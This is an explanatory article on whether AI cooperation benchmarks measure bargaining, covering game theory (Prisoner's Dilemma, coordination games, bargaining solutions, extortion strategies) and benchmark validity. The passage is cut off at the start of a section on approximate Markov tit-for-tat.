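# Do cooperation benchmarks for AI test bargaining?

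## What are cooperation benchmarks supposed to measure?

A cooperation benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system behaves towards other agents when all of them could gain by working together. Agents here include people, firms and programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model that can send messages and place orders. Researchers put several AI systems through the same situations and compare their scores.

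Most groups of AI agents still answer to one owner, but agents with different owners are starting to meet on shared infrastructure, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation and four other funders. Different owners have different goals, so their agents may not cooperate, which gives tests of cooperation a practical use. Many of these tests borrow their situations from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

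### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome. In the best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

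| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets one point more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two players who each look after their own payoff will both defect and end up at (1,1). Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting.

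Both players would still rather have (2,2) than (1,1). Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is therefore not Pareto-optimal. Mutual cooperation is, but so are the lopsided outcomes (3,0) and (0,3), since any move away from (3,0) would leave A worse off, and likewise for B at (0,3). Choosing mutual cooperation as the right answer therefore requires a further reason. The reason could be that (2,2) has the largest total, that it treats the players alike, or that it is the only outcome both of them prefer to the equilibrium. All of these reasons favor (2,2) in this game, which is probably why hardly anyone disputes what "cooperate" means in it.

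In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, each boat fishing a lake earns more by catching more, but together the boats can empty the lake. Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### The parts of a benchmark

Researchers need environments, partners, instructions and a score to turn a game into a test. The environment may be a payoff table or a long simulated conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) calls the rules of a situation its "substrate" and the other agents in it the "background population". It treats the two separately because an agent may cope with new rules and still fail with new partners.

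Researchers can test an agent in self-play, where it is paired with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. They can also test it in cross-play, where it is paired with partners that other people trained or built independently of it.

Instructions matter most for language models, which get their goals from a written prompt. A model told to collect points for itself has a reason to defect that a model told to help the group lacks. Finally, the score turns behaviour into a number, such as the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated or the group's total payoff.

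These choices can change how cooperative a model appears. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents 240 tasks in which a model works in a team of two to five members. In the tasks on handling conflict, a teammate with a fixed script presses for its own split and threatens to leave. The instructions tell the model to seek the highest combined score for both sides. A run earns 1 if it meets every criterion, including an optimal agreement, 0.5 if the model holds firm without full success, and 0 if it gives in. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fully passed 14% of the tests, although their agreements kept most of the value available to the two sides together. Judged only on joint value, the same runs would have seemed fairly cooperative. Because the instructions also define which agreement is best, the model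 never has to work out with its partner what would count as a good split.

### Ability and disposition

An agent may fail to cooperate because it cannot, or because it does not tend to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities, also called dispositions (what it tends to do).

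In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's cooperation rate doesn't show whether it understands the game. A one-line program that always cooperates has a perfect cooperation rate and no understanding. It also gets 0 every time it meets a defector. Few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit, which is why the foundation warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism. Another agent may understand the payoff table perfectly, predict that its partner will cooperate, and defect to get 3 instead of 2.

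A low score has at least two possible explanations, and there is decent evidence that the model's disposition is often the right one. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports results from the CoopEval benchmark, in which six language models averaged 0.072 on social dilemmas, where 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for the cooperative outcome. In the same games, the models averaged 0.801 once they could agree on contracts that moved payoffs between them. Evidently they could find the cooperative outcome when the contracts made it in their own interest, though for that reason the higher score doesn't prove goodwill either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also supports the disposition explanation. The models it covers all came close to the theoretical benchmarks in auctions and guessing games, yet they differed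 48-fold in how much they cooperated. The company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

Researchers can try to design tests that separate ability from disposition. Wu and colleagues first give each model the task alone, with all the facts, and score its teamwork only on tasks it solves that way. In the conflict tests, the flagship models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs and then accepted its weaker offer in 81%. This suggests a readiness to yield, though the score may still partly reflect inability, because finding the best split with all the facts is easier than persuading a stubborn partner to accept it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, try to measure disposition directly. They define cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes and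 place it on a scale from −3 to +3. They treat it as separate from competitiveness because an agent can be high on both, as players in team sports are.

A score can also reflect a fault in the test setup rather than ability or disposition. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked the raw transcripts of their earlier study, which included a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. The error contaminated measurements in every type of game and invalidated the published profile of one model.

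### Construct validity

Researchers can't measure an agent's ability to cooperate directly, as they can a person's height. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains is a theoretical quantity that researchers can only estimate through indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, and researchers have recently applied it to AI benchmarks.

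*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. It breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim based on the result. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the definitions they gave for their phenomena, 47.8% were contested, with several possible meanings or no clear one. Definitions of "cooperation" seem likely to be contested too.

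A cooperation benchmark should cover the whole ability its designers claim to test, a property psychologists call content validity. An arithmetic test with only addition problems may measure addition very well and still be a poor test of arithmetic. If cooperation includes agreeing on terms as well as resisting the temptation to defect, a benchmark consisting only of Prisoner's Dilemmas has the same fault, however carefully it is built.

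Another question is whether a benchmark's scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to capture, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. For capabilities, benchmarks in different groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks in the same group, so the labels may not mark separate abilities. The model rankings from one well-known measure of bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. All 56 benchmarks consist of single exchanges without a partner, so the study gives no direct evidence about cooperation games. It does give a reason to check whether two tests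 with "cooperation" in their titles measure the same thing, and whether a cooperation score mostly reflects general capability. Wu and colleagues report that general capability predicts much of the overall score on their own benchmark, but that models of nearly equal capability differ by up to 11 points as teammates.

The third question is whether the score predicts behaviour in new situations, which matters most to anyone about to deploy an agent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines this for tests of common sense by comparing scores with outcomes outside the test. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging agent benchmarks by how well the ranking on known tasks matches the ranking on unseen ones. They cite an industrial maintenance contest in which the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning and −0.13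 for execution. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The execution figure is only suggestive, because it comes from 13 entries and is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a moderate positive one.

There are more specific reasons to worry about cooperation benchmarks. In game theory, multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 100 leaves the game unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the scale of the payoffs nevertheless changed how much language models cooperated, by amounts that varied with the model and the language of the prompt. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, add that different motives can produce identical behaviour in a test. An agent that cooperates with a copy of itself because it cares about its group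 should continue even when the copy's rewards conflict with its own, while an agent that cooperates because the two happen to share goals should stop. A benchmark in which the copies' goals never diverge cannot distinguish between these agents.

### What the field says it measures

Researchers describe the ability that cooperation benchmarks are supposed to measure broadly. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that set out the field's agenda, describe the field's aim as helping individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They say cooperation requires four things: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that hold, and having institutions such as norms or laws. They take the agents' preferences as given. They also argue that opportunities to cooperate are widespread, because the great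 majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes contain at least some common interest.

Bargaining was part of the research agenda from the start. Dafoe and colleagues complain that research on aligning a single AI with its user gives too little priority to bargaining, trust and commitment, and they make problems among several parties with their own preferences central to the new field. But they also say the field will turn from zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, towards social dilemmas, and they call improving joint welfare "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given set of agents. That is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to accept where several agreements would improve everyone's position and each party prefers a different one.

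Later statements are at least as broad. Smith and colleagues say they measure "general cooperative intelligence", meaning the ability to find and use opportunities for mutual gain with diverse partners in diverse contexts. *CooperBench* (2026), a test for agents that write software together, describes cooperation as depending on the ability to communicate intentions, understand others' goals and negotiate compatible solutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto-optimal as conflict, and mentions cases where parties could split a resource in several ways but make incompatible demands. The definitions are still far from settled. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* lists definitions and metrics among the work it would still like to fund.

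### Two firms and one contract

Suppose a workshop that makes bicycle frames and a company that sells bicycles each use an AI agent to negotiate a deal. The workshop's agent seeks payment on delivery, and the bicycle company's agent seeks ninety days to pay. Either contract would leave both firms better off than no contract, and we assume that neither agent can cheat after signing. Game theorists would call this a bargaining problem.

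Suppose both agents have excellent scores on the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, where each reliably picks the cooperative action. In this negotiation, it is unclear which action that is. The deal falls through if both hold out for their own terms, and if both give way at the same moment, they swap positions and still have no contract. Each could defend its proposal as fair, the workshop by citing its wage bill and the company by citing how long bicycles sit in the shop. Do the agents' high scores give the two firms any reason to expect a contract?

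## How does a conflict over division differ from a social dilemma?

Neither firm's agent has an incentive to wreck a deal. If the bicycle company's agent is certain to insist on ninety days, the workshop does better by accepting than by holding out, and the same is true for the company if the workshop's agent is certain to insist on payment on delivery. Each contract is therefore an equilibrium, and the agents' problem is to settle on the same one, which game theorists call equilibrium selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players can see that they should cooperate, but each gains by defecting.

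### Three coordination games

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) sort games like the contract by how much the players disagree about the equilibria. They call a game a coordination problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players can reach only by coordinating their choices. Their three examples share one story. Two friends, A and B, each buy a ticket for a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert without knowing which the other has bought, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. The first number in each pair is A's payoff.

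| | Pure coordination | Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Bach** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Both choose Stravinsky** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **They choose differently** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the pure coordination game, the friends don't care which concert they attend, so they can fail only by wrongly predicting each other's choice. In both versions of Bach or Stravinsky (called the battle of the sexes in older textbooks), A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's favorite together than to their own favorite alone. Both versions are bargaining problems because they have several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players have conflicting preferences over them.

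A bargaining problem is symmetric if swapping the players' payoffs in any pair the game allows gives a pair it also allows. The middle column is symmetric because it contains both (3,2) and (2,3). The right-hand column is asymmetric because it contains (4,1) but not (1,4).

Neither version of Bach or Stravinsky is a social dilemma, because a player whose friend is already at the concert hall gains nothing by going elsewhere. But a game can be both a social dilemma and a conflict over division if its players are tempted to defect and also disagree about the terms of cooperation. Stastny and colleagues built one such game for their training experiments.

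### Why a coin toss settles the symmetric game

Suppose the friends in the symmetric game can't communicate and want to treat each other alike. One way is for each to pick their own favorite with probability 3/5. If A picks Bach with that probability, B expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Bach and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Stravinsky, so B can't gain by changing, and the same calculation holds for A. This equilibrium treats the friends equally, but both do badly. They meet only 48% of the time and each expects 1.2. If they always met at one friend's favorite, even the friend who gave in would get 2.

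The players do much better if they flip a coin that both can see and agree to choose Bach for heads and Stravinsky for tails. Each then expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin comes up heads and A goes to hear Bach, B gets 2 by going too and 0 by staying away. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium because a shared signal links the players' choices.

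Stastny and colleagues argue that the coin is the reasonable solution on almost anyone's idea of fairness. They use welfare functions, rules that rank outcomes for the group, and ask only that such a rule be impartial, meaning that its verdict doesn't change when the players trade places. An impartial rule has to rank (3,2) and (2,3) equally, so it gives neither friend an argument for their own concert. (A rule that looks only at the total is indifferent here, since the total is 5 at either concert and also under the coin.)

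Both players must observe the same coin and be willing to obey it. Stastny and colleagues admit that they assume this willingness in whoever deploys the agents. The assumption seems mild in a game this even, though a stubborn player could still refuse the coin and wait for the other to give way.

### What focal points add

People can often coordinate without flipping a coin. According to the American Economic Association, the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. The payoffs don't favor Grand Central, but it works because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

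Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish two sources of salience. Some outcomes stand out because of their payoffs, such as an equal split or the largest total. Others stand out because of labels that game theory leaves out, such as a river where two armies might both halt, or the custom of saying "heads or tails" and never "tails or heads". Schelling thought that labels would work even when they favored one side, since the disadvantaged player would see that holding out gains nothing. *Anchoring for coordination* describes one of his examples, in which matching on heads pays one player $3 and the other $1, matching on tails reverses the amounts, and most pairs still settle on heads.

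Controlled experiments give this idea less support. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels help people coordinate much less once the payoffs differ even slightly. Isoni and colleagues report that when two options labelled X and Y paid both players $5, 76% of people chose X, so two people drawn at random would match 64% of the time. When X instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y reversed those payoffs, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

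The result depends partly on presentation. In another experiment in the same review, two players claimed discs lying on a grid, and each got nothing if both claimed the same disc. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, about three-quarters of the players claimed the one nearer their own base, and pairs captured 64.8% of the available money, against 48.6% when neither disc was nearer. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, closeness made little difference (36.9% against 35.0%). In a variant where one player got more at either equilibrium, the payoffs were unequal but nobody disagreed about where to meet, and players reached agreement more often than in Bach or Stravinsky. People apparently accept inequality more easily than a conflict over who gives way.

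A small asymmetry between the players can also determine which outcome they reach. In a version of Bach or Stravinsky where coordinating gave one player 600 points and the other 200, pairs reached one particular player's favorite outcome 19% of the time. Giving that player an outside option worth only 100 points, which the player had no good reason to take, raised the figure to 63%. Letting that player send one non-binding message raised it to 96%. When players could exchange offers for 90 seconds, they looked first for the largest total, then for the least unequal way to divide it, and used labels only to break the remaining ties.

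That order of priorities helps when one outcome can have both the largest total and an equal split. No outcome in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has both, because Bach has the larger total and Stravinsky has the equal payoffs. Isoni and colleagues say they knew of no experiment on games with this kind of conflict, apart from some whose other features made the results hard to interpret.

### Four rules for the asymmetric game

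Economists have proposed several welfare functions for choosing among agreements. Most measure each player's gain over the disagreement point, the payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky the disagreement point is (0,0), so gains and payoffs are the same. The friends may also use a weighted coin. If *p* is the chance of Bach, A expects 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* and B expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*.

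The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs. Bach gives 4 + 1 = 5 and Stravinsky gives 2 + 2 = 4. If a weighted coin picks Bach with probability *p*, the expected sum is 4 + *p*, which is highest when *p* is 1, so the rule always picks Bach.

The egalitarian rule maximizes the gain of whoever gains least. The smallest gain is 1 under Bach and 2 under Stravinsky. If a weighted coin picks Bach with probability *p*, the smallest expected gain is 2 − *p*. This is highest when *p* is 0, so the rule always selects Stravinsky.

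The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Bach and Stravinsky tie, since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2 = 4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives expected gains of 3 and 1.5, and their product is higher, at 4.5. If the coin picks Bach with probability *p*, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is largest at *p* = 1/2, so the Nash rule selects the fair coin.

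The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. The fair coin gives A 3 and B 1.5, or 75% of the maximum in each case, so this rule also selects it.

These last two calculations give the same answer because rescaling one player's payoffs does not change the solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, treats a payoff as a measure of one person's preferences, with no fixed unit, so doubling or halving all of A's payoffs leaves A's preferences unchanged. Nash also requires that the solution leave no joint gain unclaimed, treat the players equally when the problem is symmetric, and stay the same when the players lose only options they would not have chosen. Only the product rule meets these conditions. Nash counts a problem as symmetric if *some* choice of units makes it so. The asymmetric game qualifies, because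 halving A's payoffs makes the two concerts worth (2,1) and (1,2).

Whether this game is asymmetric depends on whether A's points can be compared with B's. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules assume that they can. The comparison is easy if A and B are firms and the points are money, though it may still be the wrong one if one firm is close to bankruptcy. It is hard to say what the comparison would mean if A and B are friends and the points measure how much each enjoys the music.

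People seem to divide things equally by different measures, depending on what they know about each other's payoffs. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of a prize, and the prizes differed in value. Players who knew only their own prize often split the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes, they often equalized their expected winnings instead, which gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Under Nash's rule, each player would get 50 tickets in either case.

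A shared coin also doesn't settle the argument permanently. Suppose A has something else to do and gets 1 if the friends fail to meet, while B still gets 0. The values of the concerts haven't changed, but the four rules now give four different answers.

| Rule | What it looks for | Choice when disagreement is worth (0,0) | Choice when disagreement is worth (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Largest sum | Bach: (4, 1) | Bach: (4, 1) |
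| **Egalitarian** | Largest gain for whoever gains least | Stravinsky: (2, 2) | Bach 1/3 of the time: (2.67, 1.67) |
| **Nash** | Largest product of gains | Bach 1/2 of the time: (3, 1.5) | Bach 3/4 of the time: (3.5, 1.25) |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Equal fractions of each player's best gain | Bach 1/2 of the time: (3, 1.5) | Bach 4/7 of the time: (3.14, 1.43) |

The friends might all the same agree to toss a coin, and then fall out over how to weight it.

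The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ on whether removing an option that nobody would choose can change the split. Suppose two players divide 10 points, and both rules give 5 each. Then a new regulation forbids B from receiving more than 5. Nash's rule still gives (5,5), because the players would have chosen that split anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives roughly (6.67,3.33), because the most B could receive has halved while A's maximum is unchanged. Both results have some appeal, since the regulation left the original split available but removed the high demand from which B might have bargained down.

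Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, suggests why different groups might favor different rules. If two people are making something worth $1, and either could run off with the unfinished article and sell it for 60 cents, the penalty for theft must cover the difference between 60 cents and the smaller of the two agreed shares. An equal split needs a penalty of only 10 cents, less than any other division, so it is the easiest norm to enforce. Under other ways of catching and punishing cheats, the easiest norm to enforce is the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky one. The paper offers a theory about which norms would be easy to sustain but no data on which ones people actually have. If the theory is right, two communities that enforce their agreements differently could arrive at different ideas of a fair deal, and each would find its own idea natural.

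### Reasonable and unreasonable disagreement

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where separately trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with no shared coin, for example, A's owner might train it to maximize the sum of payoffs while B's owner trains it to help the worse-off player. A then goes to Bach, B goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0, the outcome that all four rules rank last.

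This can happen without selfishness. If the agents swap rules, so that A cares about the worse-off player and B about the sum, each goes to the concert the other prefers, A to Stravinsky and B to Bach, and they still get 0. Making both agents more generous would help only if it also led them to choose the same concert.

Not every outcome is defensible. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, worth (15,10) and (1,11) to players A and B. Both are Pareto-optimal, since B does slightly better in the second. But (15,10) has the larger sum (25 against 12), the larger minimum (10 against 1) and the larger product (150 against 11). If B held out for (1,11), it could not honestly claim to be applying a different idea of fairness.

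No impartial rule would prefer (1,11) to (15,10). If the players trade places in (15,10), the result is (10,15), which an impartial rule must rank equally with (15,10), and both players do better under (10,15) than under (1,11). The same test doesn't settle asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Trading places in (4,1) gives (1,4), which is worse than (2,2) for A and better for B, and trading places in (2,2) changes nothing, so reasonable people can disagree about which outcome to prefer.

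The argument again assumes that the players' points are comparable. Lotteries complicate it slightly, because an egalitarian would give (1,11) a one-in-three chance, which brings both players' expected scores to 10.33. Even so, none of the four rules would choose (1,11) with certainty.

### The many ways to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Stastny and colleagues contrast bargaining problems with the usual test environments, which they say have a single cooperative outcome that all agents can agree on. This description fits a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation, with payoffs of (2,2), is the obvious goal. But most researchers who study cooperation let the players meet repeatedly, and repetition greatly changes the set of equilibria.

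If the players know which round is the last, both defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this case, but that cooperation becomes feasible when the players can't anticipate how long the game will last.

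According to the folk theorem, if a repeated game has no known end and the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could reach by some pattern of play can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The players follow the pattern and punish anyone who departs from it, so that the player loses more than it gained by departing. Stastny and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium amounts to a norm, with a rule for how to behave and a sanction for breaking it.

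In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. If both players cooperate for two rounds, and in every third round A defects while B cooperates, A averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 7/3 and B averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3. Both do better than the 1 they get from mutual defection. The result is Pareto-optimal, since no mixture of the four outcomes gives B more than 4/3 without giving A less than 7/3.

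B will keep to this lopsided arrangement if it is patient enough. Suppose that any departure leads to mutual defection forever. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before A's turn to do so, when it could get 3 and avoid the coming 0. Even then, B will cooperate if it values each round at about 83% or more of the one before. Plain mutual cooperation requires only 50%, so the lopsided arrangement is harder to sustain. Players patient enough to sustain it can equally sustain its mirror image at (4/3,7/3).

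The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has many Pareto-optimal equilibria, and A and B disagree about which is best, so it is a bargaining problem by the definition above. This is easy to miss because the game is symmetric and (2,2) stands out. That outcome has the largest sum and the largest minimum. Its product of gains over mutual defection is 1 × 1 = 1, compared with 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 for the lopsided pattern. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects (2,2), because the two players' best attainable payoffs are equal.

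### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal division of the gains in their own favor with a strategy that remembers only the previous round. They called these strategies extortionate.

With the payoffs used here, one such strategy has A cooperate with probability 2/3 after any round in which B cooperated, and defect after any round in which B defected. Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. If B cooperates in a share *c* of the rounds, A cooperates in a share 2*c*/3. Each player gets 1 point under mutual defection, so B averages 1 − *c* + 2(2*c*/3) = 1 + *c*/3, and A averages 1 − 2*c*/3 + 2*c* = 1 + 4*c*/3.

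Whatever B does, A's gain over mutual defection is four times B's. B's own average rises with *c*, so a B that cares only about its score should cooperate in every round. The players then get 7/3 and 4/3, the lopsided division that the folk theorem allows. A can choose a multiple larger than four, but as the multiple grows, B's best score falls towards 1 and B has less reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. B can refuse to cooperate, reducing both players' payoffs, in the hope that A will lower its demand. Refusing is futile if A has fixed its strategy. The total gain is 5/3, of which B receives 1/3, or 20%. Isoni and colleagues report that people in ultimatum experiments often reject offers below 20%, and that average offers tend to be between 40%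 and 50%.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), one of several replies, argues that the advantage can't last in an evolving population. An extortioner always does at least as well as its partner in this game, but when two extortioners meet, each cooperates less often than the other did the round before, until both defect permanently and get 1. More cooperative strategies can therefore easily invade a population of extortioners.

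People also resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against computer programs, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate and others were generous, which here means that they never earned more than their partner but still rewarded cooperation. The students had similar financial reasons to cooperate with both, yet they cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their own partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

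*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. It is hard to say whether the longer games or the players' knowledge made the difference. One natural reading is that people refuse a bad deal partly to get a better one, and stop refusing when they realize that the opponent won't change its strategy. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion is also harder to discourage when players earn a bonus for coming out ahead.

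B can commit itself too. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by giving up extortion. Suppose that B always cooperates after A has cooperated, and cooperates one time in five after A has defected. If A plays the extortionate strategy above, in the long run A averages 11/7 points per round (about 1.57) and B averages 8/7 (about 1.14). If A always cooperates instead, both get 2. A still scores more than B by extorting, but earns 3/7 of a point less per round than it would by cooperating.

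The contest now looks a lot like Bach or Stravinsky. A prefers the outcome where B gives way, (7/3,4/3), and B prefers the outcome where A gives way, (2,2). If neither gives way, both do worse than under either agreement. The players are in similar positions, since each is trying to be the one who can't back down, and calling one an extortioner and the other fair-minded hides this. The difference is that every impartial rule supports (2,2) rather than A's demand.

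### When the dilemma itself is lopsided

That support for (2,2) comes from the payoffs being symmetric, and a social dilemma doesn't have to have symmetric payoffs. Suppose that A benefits more than B when both cooperate:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is still a social dilemma, but the four rules no longer all prescribe the same way to play the repeated game. Under the utilitarian and Nash rules, both players should cooperate in every round, which gives A 4 and B 2. Under the egalitarian rule, B should defect in two rounds out of five while A keeps cooperating, which gives both players 2.4. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B should defect in one round out of six.

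Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma because it is symmetric and "everybody cooperates" is salient, though it is not the only efficient equilibrium when the game is repeated. In the lopsided version, the label "cooperate" may still be salient enough for the agents to coordinate on it, and two agents trained on the ordinary game might well play (4,2). But an egalitarian B would defect in two of every five rounds for the sake of fairness, and an A that had learned to punish defection could not tell from a single move that B wasn't cheating.

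## Do agents that cooperate in social dilemmas also cooperate in bargaining problems?

Agents that cooperate in social dilemmas often fail to cooperate in bargaining problems if they were trained separately. Stastny and colleagues presented evidence for this at two workshops of the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in the paper that introduced normative disagreement. Their paper appears to be the first to directly compare the two kinds of game using independently trained agents. They used two training methods known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas to train agents on four games, then paired agents from different training runs. The final paper shows most results as charts, so some numbers below come from a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*.

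### LOLA, which anticipates the partner's learning

Both methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to get more reward. The simplest way to train two agents is to let each adjust its policy as if the other's would stay the same. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls these agents naive learners. In the paper's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they had learned to defect almost all the time.

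Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, LOLA for short, that takes the partner's learning into account. Their agents remember only the previous round, so five probabilities describe a policy completely: the chance of cooperating at the start, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible results. Let *a* and *b* stand for the policies of players A and B, *V* for A's expected reward and *U* for B's. If A is a LOLA agent, it updates its policy in three steps:

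1. It predicts B's next learning step by assuming that B is a naive learner. B would then change *b* by η × ∂*U*/∂*b*, a small step in the direction that raises *U* fastest.
2. It estimates its own reward after that step, which is roughly *V* + η × (∂*V*/∂*b*) × (∂*U*/∂*b*).
3. It changes *a* in the direction that raises this estimate.

A naive learner follows ∂*V*/∂*a* alone. LOLA adds the term η × (∂*V*/∂*b*) × (∂²*U*/∂*a*∂*b*), where ∂*V*/∂*b* measures how much A gains from a change in B's policy, and ∂²*U*/∂*a*∂*b* measures how much A's policy affects what B learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains if B cooperates more, and B has a reason to learn to cooperate if A cooperates only with cooperators. The extra term therefore pushes A towards reciprocity.

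Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06, close to the −1 of constant cooperation. They learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) in 81% of cases, compared with about 21% for naive learners. Each agent pursues its own reward, and the method includes no measure of fairness or group welfare. The terms on which two agents end up cooperating are a by-product of how their training happened to go.

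### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which punishes deviations

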